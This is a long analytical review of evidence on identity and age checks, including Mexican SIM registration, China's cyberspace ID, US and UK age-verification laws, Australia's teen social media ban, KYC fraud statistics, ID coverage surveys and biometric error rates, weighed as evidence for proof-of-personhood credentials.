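Mexico is on its third attempt to register mobile phone users. It introduced the first register in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Biometric Update's *Mexico's national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances* reports that the register had been "compromised and put up for sale on the black market". The Supreme Court struck down a second scheme, from 2021, according to Yucatán Magazine's *Mexico bans burner phones*. Since January 9, 2026, phone companies have again had to link every line to a named customer. They must suspend unregistered lines except for emergency calls, according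 to Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico* (2026).

The Mexican rule is partly meant to reduce telephone scams, but it is less than a year old, so it's too early to expect a reliable result. It has also given scammers a new pretext. Riviera Maya News' *Mexico's Mandatory Cellphone Registration Opens Door to New Digital Fraud, Experts Warn* describes fears that criminals will pose as phone companies and ask people to "register". Honest customers who ignore messages about registering, or who lack the right documents, risk losing their line.

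A criminal can use a number registered to someone else. The GSMA warned that SIM registration could create an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered SIM cards. This also matters outside phone crime, because many websites treat a phone number as rough proof that a new user is a separate person.

### China's online number

China has long required platforms to collect their users' real names, though enforcement was patchy for years. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* compares its rules with South Korea's and notes that both governments justified them as a way to deter fraud, slander and rumour. A before-and-after comparison like Cho and Kim's would be much less informative in China because the state also censors posts, so either the real-name rules or censorship could explain a fall in rude or critical posts.

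The government has since added a system that hides users' names from websites that accept it. Under rules in force since July 15, 2025, a person can scan their identity document with a phone, submit a face scan and receive an online number to use instead of their name, according to Nationality for All's *China* (2026). Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025) gives the official count for May 2025, during the service's trial phase. People had downloaded the app 16 million times, and 6 million had obtained an ID and used it about 12.5 million times in total.

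That is roughly two uses per ID, in a country with more than a billion internet users. The service is voluntary, and most people already had accounts that worked without it. The count predates the official launch, so it can't show whether use has grown since, but it suggests that a promise of more privacy was not enough to get people to enrol quickly.

The official argument for the number is sound but limited. A website that never receives a name can't leak it, and South Korea shows the risk of letting websites hold tens of millions of identity numbers. But the China Media Project points out that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, now stands between users and platforms. Two human rights groups, CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025), warned that the draft measure would further restrict free expression. Unlike a personhood credential, China's system protects people mainly from websites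 and not from the issuer, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who fears the police.

### American age checks and where people went

Age checks don't, in principle, require a name, and age-check laws have produced better data than identity laws. Starting with Louisiana in January 2023, US states required websites with a lot of adult content to check that visitors were adults, using a government ID or a commercial service. By January 2026, 25 states had age-verification laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The laws took effect at different times, so researchers can compare states.

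*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses a "synthetic control", a blend of states without the law that stands in for a state with it. Suppose searches for a website stand at 80 in Louisiana before the law, 100 in a second state and 60 in a third. An equal blend of the other two also gives 80, so it can stand in for Louisiana. If those two states later move to 110 and 70, the blend moves to 90, which is the estimate for Louisiana without the law. If Louisiana is actually at 45, the estimated effect of the law is to halve searches. Real blends have to match a state's past over many weeks. Lang and colleagues registered their plan in advance and ran the analysis in many reasonable ways, so they couldn't just pick the most striking version.

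Three months after the laws passed, Google searches for the largest website that complied were 51% lower than in the synthetic states, and searches for the largest website that ignored the laws were 48.1% higher, according to the abstract of *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Searches also rose for VPNs, software that routes a user's traffic through another place so that a person in Louisiana can appear to be in New York. A later version of the paper, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), came out when more than 20 states had followed Louisiana.

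The 51% fall in searches for the compliant site and the 48.1% rise in searches for the noncompliant one are percentages of different amounts, so the net change depends on how popular each site was beforehand. If the compliant site had started with three times as many searches, 300 would have become 147 while 100 became 148, a net fall of about a quarter. If the two had started with equal numbers, the total would hardly have changed. In either case, many of the people who stopped searching for a site that checked ages seem to have looked for one that didn't.

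Part of the fall came from sites blocking whole states instead of checking visitors' ages. Ford (2025) notes in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, a second study of search data, that many adult sites, including Pornhub, did this. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a count of 23 US states where Pornhub was blocked by February 2026. Adults in those states lost access to a legal website even if they were willing to prove their age.

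Search data has other limits. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticises Ford's study for falling into familiar traps. The publication covers the identity industry, but the criticism is fair, because people who search for "VPN" may not use one, or may want one for other reasons. The data also doesn't show searchers' ages, so it can't show whether the laws kept children out, which was their purpose. VPNs may also distort the comparison between states. If somebody in Louisiana uses a VPN to appear to be in New York, their later searches may count towards New York's total, which raises the figure for the state without the law and exaggerates the law's effect.

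Records of what individuals do online would be better. *Age-verification laws and adult websites* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) describes a study that uses such records to measure how the laws change the time people spend on adult sites.

### A whole country at once

The UK has required pornography sites to check ages since July 25, 2025. The duty began across the country on a single day, so no unaffected part of Britain is available for building a synthetic control. Raw traffic figures are not an adequate substitute, because a fall in visits from British addresses combines adults and children who gave up with people who turned on a VPN and now appear to be abroad.

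A VPN is very likely to get a visitor past the age checks on adult websites. For *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), researchers tested 154 adult websites subject to European age-check rules, using two commercial VPN services to connect from countries without such rules. One site appeared to detect and block VPNs, and two others checked every visitor's age regardless of location. Visitors could enter the remaining 151 without an age check by appearing to be in another country.

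Governments may respond by restricting VPNs. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that lawmakers in some places are already discussing bans, and warns that the same reasoning extends to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and to open-source operating systems. Companies use VPNs to connect employees to their own networks, so enforcing age checks this way could burden people who have never visited an adult site.

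Australia has also set an age limit for social media. Since December 2025, the largest platforms have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children just before the rule took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

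The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. With 803 children in the second survey, that drop is too large to be due to chance, though some children may have become less willing to admit to having an account they aren't supposed to have. Still, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. At least 39% must therefore have used one without an account of their own, perhaps by watching videos without logging in or by borrowing somebody else's account. The rule covers accounts, so some of this use was allowed.

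AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, in which 78% of under-16s were still using social media six months into the ban, close to the regulator's figure. Only 31% had ever faced an age check by face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16, so the scans had stopped roughly one child in six. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) also attributes the surviving accounts to weak age checks.

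Pureprofile found that some children moved to YouTube Kids and Discord, and Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that nearly 22% were on Pinterest. AI chatbot use did not change significantly. All these figures concern children, so they don't show how many 17-year-olds or adults platforms mistook for 15-year-olds and locked out.

*Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the Australian government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages. That's a fair defence, since few people would scrap the drinking age because some teenagers get hold of beer. A rule that removes a fifth of accounts in a few months may also remove more once platforms take it seriously.

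### Which results would hold for proof of personhood

The drinking-age defence of imperfect checks would not work for proof of personhood. If an age check stops one child in six, that child is better off, assuming the rule is a good one, whatever happens to the other five. But one attacker can use the same weakness repeatedly to open fake accounts. If a face scan wrongly passes half of all fraudulent attempts, an attacker who can repeat it freely needs about 2,000 attempts to open 1,000 accounts. A check with Australia's error rates would hardly slow the attacker down unless it also recognised people who had already enrolled.

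Limiting how many accounts a person can open is the main purpose of a personhood credential, but none of the laws in this section aimed to do that. The studies therefore can't show whether one-per-person rules would reduce fake reviews or bot-written petitions.

The Korean results on abuse don't carry over well to personhood credentials either. Any effect the law had probably came from commenters knowing that the police could find them, and a credential is designed to make that impossible. A credential might instead reduce abuse by keeping banned users from opening new accounts, but South Korea's law didn't require websites to do this, so the Korean results aren't evidence for or against it.

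People could also evade a proof-of-personhood requirement by moving elsewhere, but how they do it depends on who imposes the requirement. If one country required every website to demand proof of personhood, its residents could turn on a VPN, as they do with age checks, and so could anyone running bots there. A VPN wouldn't help with a forum that chooses to admit only verified people, because the forum can ask everybody for proof, wherever they seem to be. People who dislike the check can still go to a rival forum, as South Koreans went to social networks, and the evidence from American searches suggests that many would when a close substitute is one click away.

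Exclusion is the finding that applies most directly to proof of personhood, as it was for banking. If an issuer of anonymous credentials relied on resident registration numbers, it would lock out the same foreigners and overseas Koreans as South Korea's websites did.

A breach like the one at Nate and Cyworld would be a greater risk for a credential's issuer than for the websites, which would hold no identity numbers. The issuer would still have to look at documents or faces, and if it kept copies, hackers could get them all by breaking into one place.

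## Official statistics on KYC and financial crime

Researchers could study the American age-check laws by comparing states with and without them, but they can't do the same for know-your-customer (KYC) rules. These rules have applied to American banks in some form since 1970 and now apply almost everywhere, so there is no country where researchers can observe financial crime without them. Governments and banks do have totals for criminal money, suspicious transactions and fraud, but both critics and defenders of KYC rely too heavily on these.

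### The 0.1% estimate

In the best-known attack on the system, the paper *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol concluded that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to the sums quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion that crime generates each year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion complying with the rules and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

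The $3 trillion figure is the weakest of these numbers. Nobody can count criminal money directly, because the people who have it hide it. Standard Chartered's *How to Effectively Tackle Financial Crime in 2020* (2020) cites the usual alternative, a UN estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year. That range is 2 to 5% of a world economy of $40 trillion. The percentages go back to a 1998 speech by the head of the International Monetary Fund. The world economy is now nearly three times that size, but people still quote the old dollar amounts.

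In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime pooled earlier studies, estimated that about $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009, and guessed that authorities had seized around 0.2% of it. In 2016 Europol, the EU police agency, divided the amounts reported by national asset recovery offices by an outside estimate of the size of illegal markets, and calculated that European authorities had confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. The UN figures carry over any errors in the earlier studies, and Europol's figure depends on national records that were often incomplete.

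These rates differ tenfold, partly because they measure different things. Some count money that police froze, while others count only money that courts finally confiscated. Some use profits and others turnover, which can include the same cocaine money at several stages of the supply chain. Every version still gives a tiny share, and even if Pol had overstated criminal income by a factor of ten, the recovered share would rise only to 1%.

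The share of criminal money recovered may not be the right test, because a system that deterred all money laundering would recover nothing and look useless by this measure. Pol complains that nobody set a better one. The system was meant to detect and prevent serious crime, but he notes that it has had no specific targets for doing so since it began in 1990.

The criminologist Michael Levi, the economist Peter Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday asked in a 2018 paper whether anyone could evaluate the anti-money-laundering system without better data. They found that the official evaluations of individual countries made little use of statistics. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the system complicated and expensive and think it "seems far from effective", but admit that effectiveness is hard to measure.

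The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Pol also calls the data "poorly validated". He has a good answer to those who defend the system by citing the money it recovers, but he hasn't shown that crime would be no higher without it.

The cost figures are also uncertain. FinCEN's estimate of about $598,700 a year for the average American bank or credit union comes to a little over $5 billion for the country's nearly 9,000 such institutions. America is about a quarter of the world economy, so that total is hard to reconcile with Pol's worldwide figure of $300 billion. Pol's figure includes other kinds of business, and FinCEN's may leave out a lot, but the size of the gap suggests that the two measure quite different things. Both cover the whole system, including monitoring and reporting, so neither gives the cost of identity checks alone, the part a personhood credential would copy.

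### Deterring, tracing and recovering

KYC could reduce crime by discouraging criminals from opening accounts, by helping the police trace them, or by helping victims and governments get money back.

The best results are for recovering stolen money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes a team, set up in 2018, that passes a victim's transaction details to the bank that received the money and asks it to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. That is far higher than 0.1%, but these are cases where somebody complained quickly and the money was still in a bank. The $679 million is about 3% of the losses people reported to the FBI that year.

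KYC may not deserve the credit, either. A bank needs only the account number and a reason to freeze an account, so it could freeze an anonymous one just as fast. The owner's name matters afterwards, when police decide whom to arrest.

Verified names can be used to trace people, but the published totals give little evidence of how well this works. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, counts 12,438 "money mules" disrupted in 2025. Mules receive stolen money and pass it on for someone else. Verified names presumably helped banks find some of them, but the count doesn't show how many led police to their recruiters, or how many cases would have failed without a name.

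Deterrence leaves no record, because nobody reports the account a criminal decided not to open. The audits of banks and incorporation agents give some reason to doubt that identity checks deter criminals, since a patient customer could usually find a careless firm. But criminals recruit mules, which they wouldn't bother to do if they could easily open accounts in invented names, so the checks must hinder them somewhat.

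### What banks report to the Treasury

FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* is the closest thing to an official count of failed identity checks. It analyses the reports that American financial firms filed in 2021. Of about 3.8 million reports, 1.6 million (42%) involved somebody exploiting an identity check, and these covered $212 billion in suspicious transactions.

FinCEN sorts the methods into three groups. In impersonation, the criminal pretends to be another person or organisation, or presents forged records. In compromise, the criminal uses stolen credentials or personal details, or abuses access that somebody gave them. In circumvention, the criminal gets around the check, for instance by using a mule or refusing to produce documents. The first three columns of numbers below are FinCEN's and come from a larger set of 2.4 million reports worth $351 billion, in which a report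 that mentions several crimes can appear several times.

| Method | Reports | Value | Share of reports | Share without "general fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 1.7 million | $200 billion | 69% | 38% |
| Compromise | 446,000 | $112 billion | 18% | 36% |
| Circumvention | 323,000 | $39 billion | 13% | 26% |

The last column leaves out "general fraud" because FinCEN counts all 1.2 million of those reports as impersonation, though they include a lot of ordinary cheque and card fraud. Without them, the three methods are much closer to equal, and the headline that most attackers impersonate somebody looks like a result of how FinCEN sorted the reports.

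FinCEN groups forged documents with forged cheque signatures and counterfeit money under "false records", a category with about 423,000 reports worth $45 billion. Takeovers of existing accounts make up about 80,000 reports and $9 billion. Identity theft, in which criminals use a real person's details to open new accounts or borrow money, accounts for 222,000 reports and $36 billion. FinCEN counts it as compromise, although a bank could also describe it as a failure to check the applicant's identity.

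These figures don't give a failure rate for identity checks, because FinCEN doesn't say how many customers the firms checked, some of the reported attempts failed, and the amounts include payments that never went through. The reports also cover only what somebody noticed. FinCEN counted about 3,000 reports of "synthetic" identities, which combine real and invented details. Rust (2026) says in *Follow the Money*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, that nearly 8% of American bank account applications in the first half of 2025 used one. The years differ, and applications include those that banks refused, but many synthetic customers are probably missing from the 2021 figures because nobody recognised them.

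### The latest fraud totals

| Place and year | Total | Change on the year before | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | Losses that people reported to the FBI's internet crime centre |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | £1.28 billion | +4% | Payment fraud reported by UK Finance's members, before any recoveries |
| EU and its close neighbours (EEA), 2024 | €4.2 billion | +17% | Fraudulent payments reported by payment firms |
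| Ireland, 2025 | €180 million | Up by more than a quarter | Fraudulent payments, in central bank figures |

The American row comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and the British row from UK Finance. The European row comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the EU's banking regulator and central bank. The Irish row comes from The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

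These totals shouldn't be used to rank the countries. More than half of the American losses involved cryptocurrency, which often doesn't pass through the payment firms that supply the European numbers. The American total also includes only losses that victims report. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true loss for 2025 at $148.2 billion, over seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate is based on the same FBI complaints, so its accuracy depends on a guess about how many victims don't report their losses.

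The breakdowns are more useful than the totals. Identity theft made up $186 million of the American losses, less than 1%. In Britain, "card ID theft", in which criminals use stolen personal details to open or take over a card account, came to £54 million, about 4%. A critic could say that KYC guards against a minor crime. A defender could say that the crime is minor because KYC guards against it. Both readings fit the figures equally well. (Banks also absorb many of these losses, so victims have less reason to report them.)

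The FBI labelled $893 million of the losses, about 4%, as AI-related. That is probably an undercount, since victims fooled by a cloned voice may not know it was cloned.

### Checking once and checking every time

Banks check who a customer is at account opening, but they also need to know whether the person making a later payment is the same customer. This second check, called authentication, has the best evidence.

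EU rules require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The customer has to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). For online payments, the resulting code works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't redirect the money.

For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate without strong authentication was twice the rate with it. When the seller's payment firm was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. Banks often skip authentication on payments they expect to be safe, such as small contactless ones, which should, if anything, lower the fraud rate for unauthenticated payments. This makes the comparison fairly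 convincing, though some payments go unauthenticated for other reasons and may be riskier.

Card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher for payments outside the EEA than for domestic ones. Some of that gap must come from thieves using stolen card numbers in places without the check, so it overstates how much fraud would disappear if every country adopted the rule. American searches for adult sites similarly shifted to sites that ignored the age-check laws.

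Credit transfers, in which a customer sends money straight to another account, show the opposite pattern. Those with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without. The EBA and ECB explain this by selection: banks require the check for large or risky transfers and waive it for safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. This explanation is sensible, but it means the transfer data can't show whether the check works. The regulators still conclude that strong authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially with cards.

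British card data suggests that criminals adapt to security checks rather than give up. Cases of thieves using stolen card details remotely rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while annual losses fell slightly, from £432 million to £424 million. UK Finance thinks that one-time passcodes, the short codes a bank sends to a customer's phone, have reduced the average amount stolen. But thieves now talk customers into reading the codes out and use them to add the stolen card to a digital wallet.

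### When everybody is who they say they are

Suppose a fraudster posing as an investment adviser online persuades a retired teacher to send £20,000 to a student's account. She logs in to her bank with her own phone and fingerprint and makes the payment. The student passed the bank's checks honestly two years ago and has agreed to forward the money for a cut. The teacher loses her money even though KYC correctly identified both account holders and strong authentication confirmed that she approved the payment.

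Frauds that trick people into making payments themselves are growing fastest. In the EEA, manipulation of the payer rose from 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024, as the total grew by 24% to €2.5 billion. Payer manipulation therefore rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, and all other transfer fraud fell slightly. In Britain, losses from payments that victims authorised themselves rose by 19% to £576 million, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5%.

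A further British distinction shows which of these scams a better identity check might stop. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a real solicitor or bank and a criminal supplies the wrong account number. Here a check on the recipient can help, and British banks now compare the name that the customer types with the name on the account. Redirection has fallen from over half of authorised-fraud losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. In "malicious payee" scams, the victim pays exactly the person they intended to, who turns out to be a crook. Those losses rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. (Some of these scams run for years before victims notice, so part of the rise may be old crime that came to light late.)

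UK Finance says that 66% of authorised fraud begins online, and wants technology companies to help pay for it. Banks have an interest in that argument, but a bank does see only the last step of a romance scam. Proof of personhood on the dating site might make it harder for one scammer to run fifty profiles. It wouldn't stop a real person with one real profile, and the FBI says criminal gangs in Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labour to run investment scams.

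Banks can catch the student's account more easily, but they do it through the monitoring that comes later in KYC. Rust describes "funnel accounts", which collect payments from many victims at different banks and are emptied as soon as the money arrives. A bank can spot that pattern even if the owner's passport is genuine. The number of American reports that mention such accounts has quadrupled since 2020. A personhood credential has no equivalent of this monitoring.

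### Totals without a comparison

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, observes that financial crime persists even as reporting increases. The rise alone doesn't show that identity checks are failing, because losses might have been much higher without them. The 2025 total would be the same whether KYC rules had kept losses from reaching $60 billion or were nearly useless and had kept them from reaching only $21 billion.

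Measuring fraud as a share of the value of payments helps a little. The EEA's fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% from 2022 to 2024, which the EBA and ECB describe as stable. But any rate from 0.0015% to 0.0025% rounds to 0.002%, so the rate could have risen by almost two-thirds without changing the published figure.

Fraud totals are informative when they cover one type of fraud that one defence targets, and when some places lack that defence. British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that haven't yet adopted chip and PIN, which makes the chip a very plausible cause of the fall.

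Nobody ran a similar test for KYC, and it is too late to run one now. Proof of personhood is new enough that a platform or government could still test it. They could introduce the requirement in some places first, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint readers, and count fake accounts the same way everywhere, starting before the rollout.

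## Surveys of who lacks identification and who would use a credential

A trial of proof of personhood would have to count the honest people who drop out as well as the fake accounts that disappear. Some people would drop out because they can't get a credential and others because they don't want one. Survey researchers have asked about both.

### Eight hundred million people without ID

The World Bank produces the standard count of people who have no official identification. The total for 2024 was about 800 million, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026), which World Bank staff helped to write. It was over 1 billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021. Part of that fall reflects changes in the Bank's methods and data sources, according to Biometric Update's *Global estimate for people without ID reduced to 850M*.

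More than half of the 800 million people without identification are children whose births nobody registered. In the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset*, the figures for children come from UNICEF's birth registration rates, and those for adults come mainly from the Global Findex, a survey of about 145,000 people in 141 economies.

In the raw survey data catalogued in IHSN's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2026), 9,826 (7.8%) of the 126,323 people who answered the question about having an ID said no. That isn't the share of the world's adults without an ID, because the survey averages about 1,000 interviews per country, so before weighting, a person in Togo counts for far more than a person in India. Nearly all adults have an ID in every region except Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025).

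In 2021, more than 85% of people without ID lived in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and 412 million lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. In nine countries, eight of them in that region, men were more likely than women to have an ID by more than five percentage points, and in Niger the gap was over 20 points. Adults in low-income countries were less likely to have an ID if they were under 25, left school early, lived in the countryside, had no job or belonged to the poorest 40%.

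The World Bank's 2021 data covers the rules on whether migrants can get national ID, but doesn't count how many lack it. Foreigners could register in the national ID system of at least 94 countries, a little over half the total. A migrant in one of the other countries may have a valid passport from home, but an issuer that accepts only the local ID would refuse her, as South Korea's real-name websites refused foreigners.

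Interviewers also asked people without ID why they had none, and people could give several reasons.

| Reason | Adults in low-income countries, 2021 | Women in countries with large gender gaps, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the necessary documents | 46% | 42% |
| Has to travel too far | 44% | 47% |
| Too expensive | 40% | 35% |

Fewer of the women in 2024 (23%) were uncomfortable handing over personal information, and 20% saw no need for an ID. So most of the obstacles are practical. The paperwork problem is also circular. At least 90 countries require everybody to show a birth certificate to register for an ID, and a woman whose parents never registered her birth may need an ID to get a birth certificate.

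These figures are a poor guide to how many of a website's current users would fail a document check. About a third of adults in low- and middle-income countries don't use the internet, according to the World Bank, and people without ID are probably overrepresented among them. A website that surveyed its own users would therefore find few people without ID. But the survey would miss some people who are offline because they have no ID. In 155 countries, people need an ID to register a mobile phone, and women without ID in the high-gap countries mention difficulty buying a SIM card more often than any other problem.

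An issuer that enrols people remotely may also be unable to use a paper ID. About 2.8 billion people had no access to an online digital ID in 2025, down from 3.3 billion in 2021, according to Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap*. In developing countries with advanced digital ID systems, only 40% of adults say they have a digital ID and 30% say they have used it.

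Personhood credentials also assume that each person controls a phone. In low- and middle-income countries, only 60% of mobile phone owners protect theirs with a password. In South Asia, nearly a fifth of people who receive government payments through a bank account have a relative or friend collect the money. A check that only the holder can pass would stop people from collecting for one another, as fingerprint readers did in Jharkhand's ration shops.

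### Papers, poverty and bank accounts

About 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, according to Microfinance Gateway's *Global Findex Database*. The most common reason people give is lack of money, so most of this is not due to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In India, the most common reason is that someone else in the family already has an account.

In the 2017 Findex survey, 20% of adults without an account at a financial institution gave a lack of documents as a reason. Respondents could choose several reasons, so some of the 20% would still have had no account under looser rules. At least 65 countries require the national ID, and no other document, to open a bank account.

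Banks also turn away customers whose papers are in order. In a practice called "de-risking", they drop a whole category of customer because checking each one costs more than the business is worth. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis used to send money home, won a court order that delayed the closure. In a 2015 World Bank survey for the G20 countries, 28% of the money-transfer firms that replied could no longer get banking services. Firms that had lost their accounts had more reason to reply, so the true share may have been lower. About two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad also reported problems with banks in a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue.

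Banks de-risk because they face penalties for accepting the wrong customer and almost none for refusing a legitimate one. An issuer of personhood credentials could have the same incentives if regulators fined it for every duplicate and nobody counted the people it refused.

Some governments have responded with simplified KYC, which requires less proof of identity and limits how the account can be used. India lets people without official documents open a "small account" with a signed photograph, and caps the balance and monthly withdrawals. Germany's regulator let refugees open basic accounts in 2015 using papers from the immigration authorities.

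The share of Indian adults with an account rose from 53% in 2014 to 80% in 2017. The small accounts can't explain the whole rise, because the government was also running a huge campaign to open accounts and banks had begun to accept Aadhaar's electronic checks. Many of the new accounts were also of little use to their owners. In 2024, 16% of Indian account owners had no active account, compared with an average of 4% in other low- and middle-income countries.

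A website could copy these tiers by letting unverified users read everything and post a few times a day. That would work fairly well against spam, because the limit makes each fake account less useful, but not for a petition or an online vote, where even one contribution per fake account is too many.

### Worn fingers and lookalike faces

Biometrics avoid the need for paperwork, but they don't work for everyone. DiResta gives some examples: manual labour wears down fingerprints, face recognition may become less reliable as people age, and some people have no eyes or hands. In 2018 the head of the authority that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. Some of the failures must have come from bad connections or people trying to use somebody else's number, but a bad connection also leaves an honest person without the service.

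In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published the best-known comparison of face recognition errors between demographic groups. It ran 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of about 8 million people. False non-matches, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, were usually less than three times as common in the worst-served group as in the best-served one. In the lower-quality photographs taken at border crossings, these errors were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

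False matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, varied much more. Many algorithms made them 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Rates were generally highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and higher for women than for men. They were also elevated for children and old people. NIST sorted people mostly by country of birth, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of skin tone.

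A false match lets the wrong person in when a phone checks its owner's face, but it keeps an honest person out when an issuer checks whether somebody has already enrolled. False matches, the error that varies most between groups, would therefore lock people out of a one-per-person system.

Suppose the duplicate check wrongly refuses 1% of newcomers from the best-served group. The formula for false matches in a large register then gives a refusal rate of about 9.5% for a group whose false-match rate is ten times as high, and about 63% for one whose rate is a hundred times as high. This assumes that everyone already enrolled belongs to the newcomer's group, which is roughly right for a national register but too pessimistic for a worldwide one. NIST also found that some algorithms for searching large lists showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, and the technology has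 improved since 2019. An issuer can avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully and testing it for these differences.

### What people tell pollsters

DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed Americans in November 2025. More than 75% were willing to use credentials for banking or health care, compared with about 25% for social media. DiResta writes that people were open to credentials for money and health as long as they remained optional. Her essay doesn't give the sample size or question wording, and it says the full report is still to come.

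A British poll seems to contradict this. Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026) reports that three-quarters of people want to interact only with verified humans online, and that nearly seven in ten would actively use platforms that require human verification. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, sponsored the poll (Stanton, 2026, *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*).

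The sponsor has an interest in the answer, but the results may not conflict much. People can want everybody else to be verified without being willing to do it themselves. "Human verification" could also mean anything from ticking a box to scanning an iris, and a respondent who pictured the box would readily say yes. A better poll would name the check, the issuer and the website, and ask whether the respondent would complete the check or use another site. The American searches for adult sites suggest that many people use another site.

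### Ninety minutes with a personhood credential

For a 2025 paper on how to design personhood credentials, Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma of Pennsylvania State University interviewed 23 people in October 2024, for about an hour and a half each. In their later slides, *Verifying Humanness*, they put the number of participants at 27. Interviewees watched a short explanatory video, considered six situations in which a service might ask for a credential, and sketched the system they would like.

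The 23 participants were not typical users, since 87% had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology. Even so, most had never heard the term "personhood credential" and guessed that it meant some kind of personal identification, often biometric. The video raised the share who could pick out the credential's main purpose from 85% to 100%.

Some participants who knew the credential's purpose still misunderstood its design. One liked the idea of a government issuer because he could then use the credential at customs, but border guards need to know who a traveller is, and the credential hides that. Another wanted all the companies involved to hold synchronised copies of users' documents, so that each could catch the others misusing them. This is nearly the opposite of unlinkable pseudonymity, in which companies can't connect their records. A third considered an iris scan less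 revealing than a face scan because "it's only scanning your iris". An iris scan is less useful for recognising someone in the street, but it is one of the best ways to identify one person among millions.

Another person trusted their bank as an issuer because of HIPAA, an American law on the privacy of medical records that has little to do with banking. People evidently rely on familiarity when they don't know the rules.

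One participant who had heard of World ID worried that if the company could check her again later, it must still be keeping something from her iris scan. She was right in principle, because an issuer that catches repeat enrolments needs something to compare newcomers with. Zero-knowledge proofs hide her identity from websites, but the issuer still needs that record. She said she would stick with email, since she knew what an email provider kept.

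Participants' preferences depended on the service:

- **Checks.** Government ID was the most popular basis for a credential in every situation except social media and AI chatbots. For chatbots, people preferred a phone number, followed by an iris scan. Many wanted both a document and a biometric for financial services.
- **Issuers.** In the paper, most participants trusted government most, then nonprofits, and liked unsupervised private companies least. Some accepted private companies for social media and chatbots, and the slides list supervised private companies as the preferred issuer for social media. One person objected to a government credential there as "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram".

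The sample is too small for the exact rankings to mean much, but the split matches DiResta's poll, in which people were much more willing to use credentials for banking and medicine than for social media. This pattern is awkward for Adler and colleagues' proposal, because the services where people would accept a credential mostly know their customers' names already, and people don't want one on the services that could use an anonymous credential.

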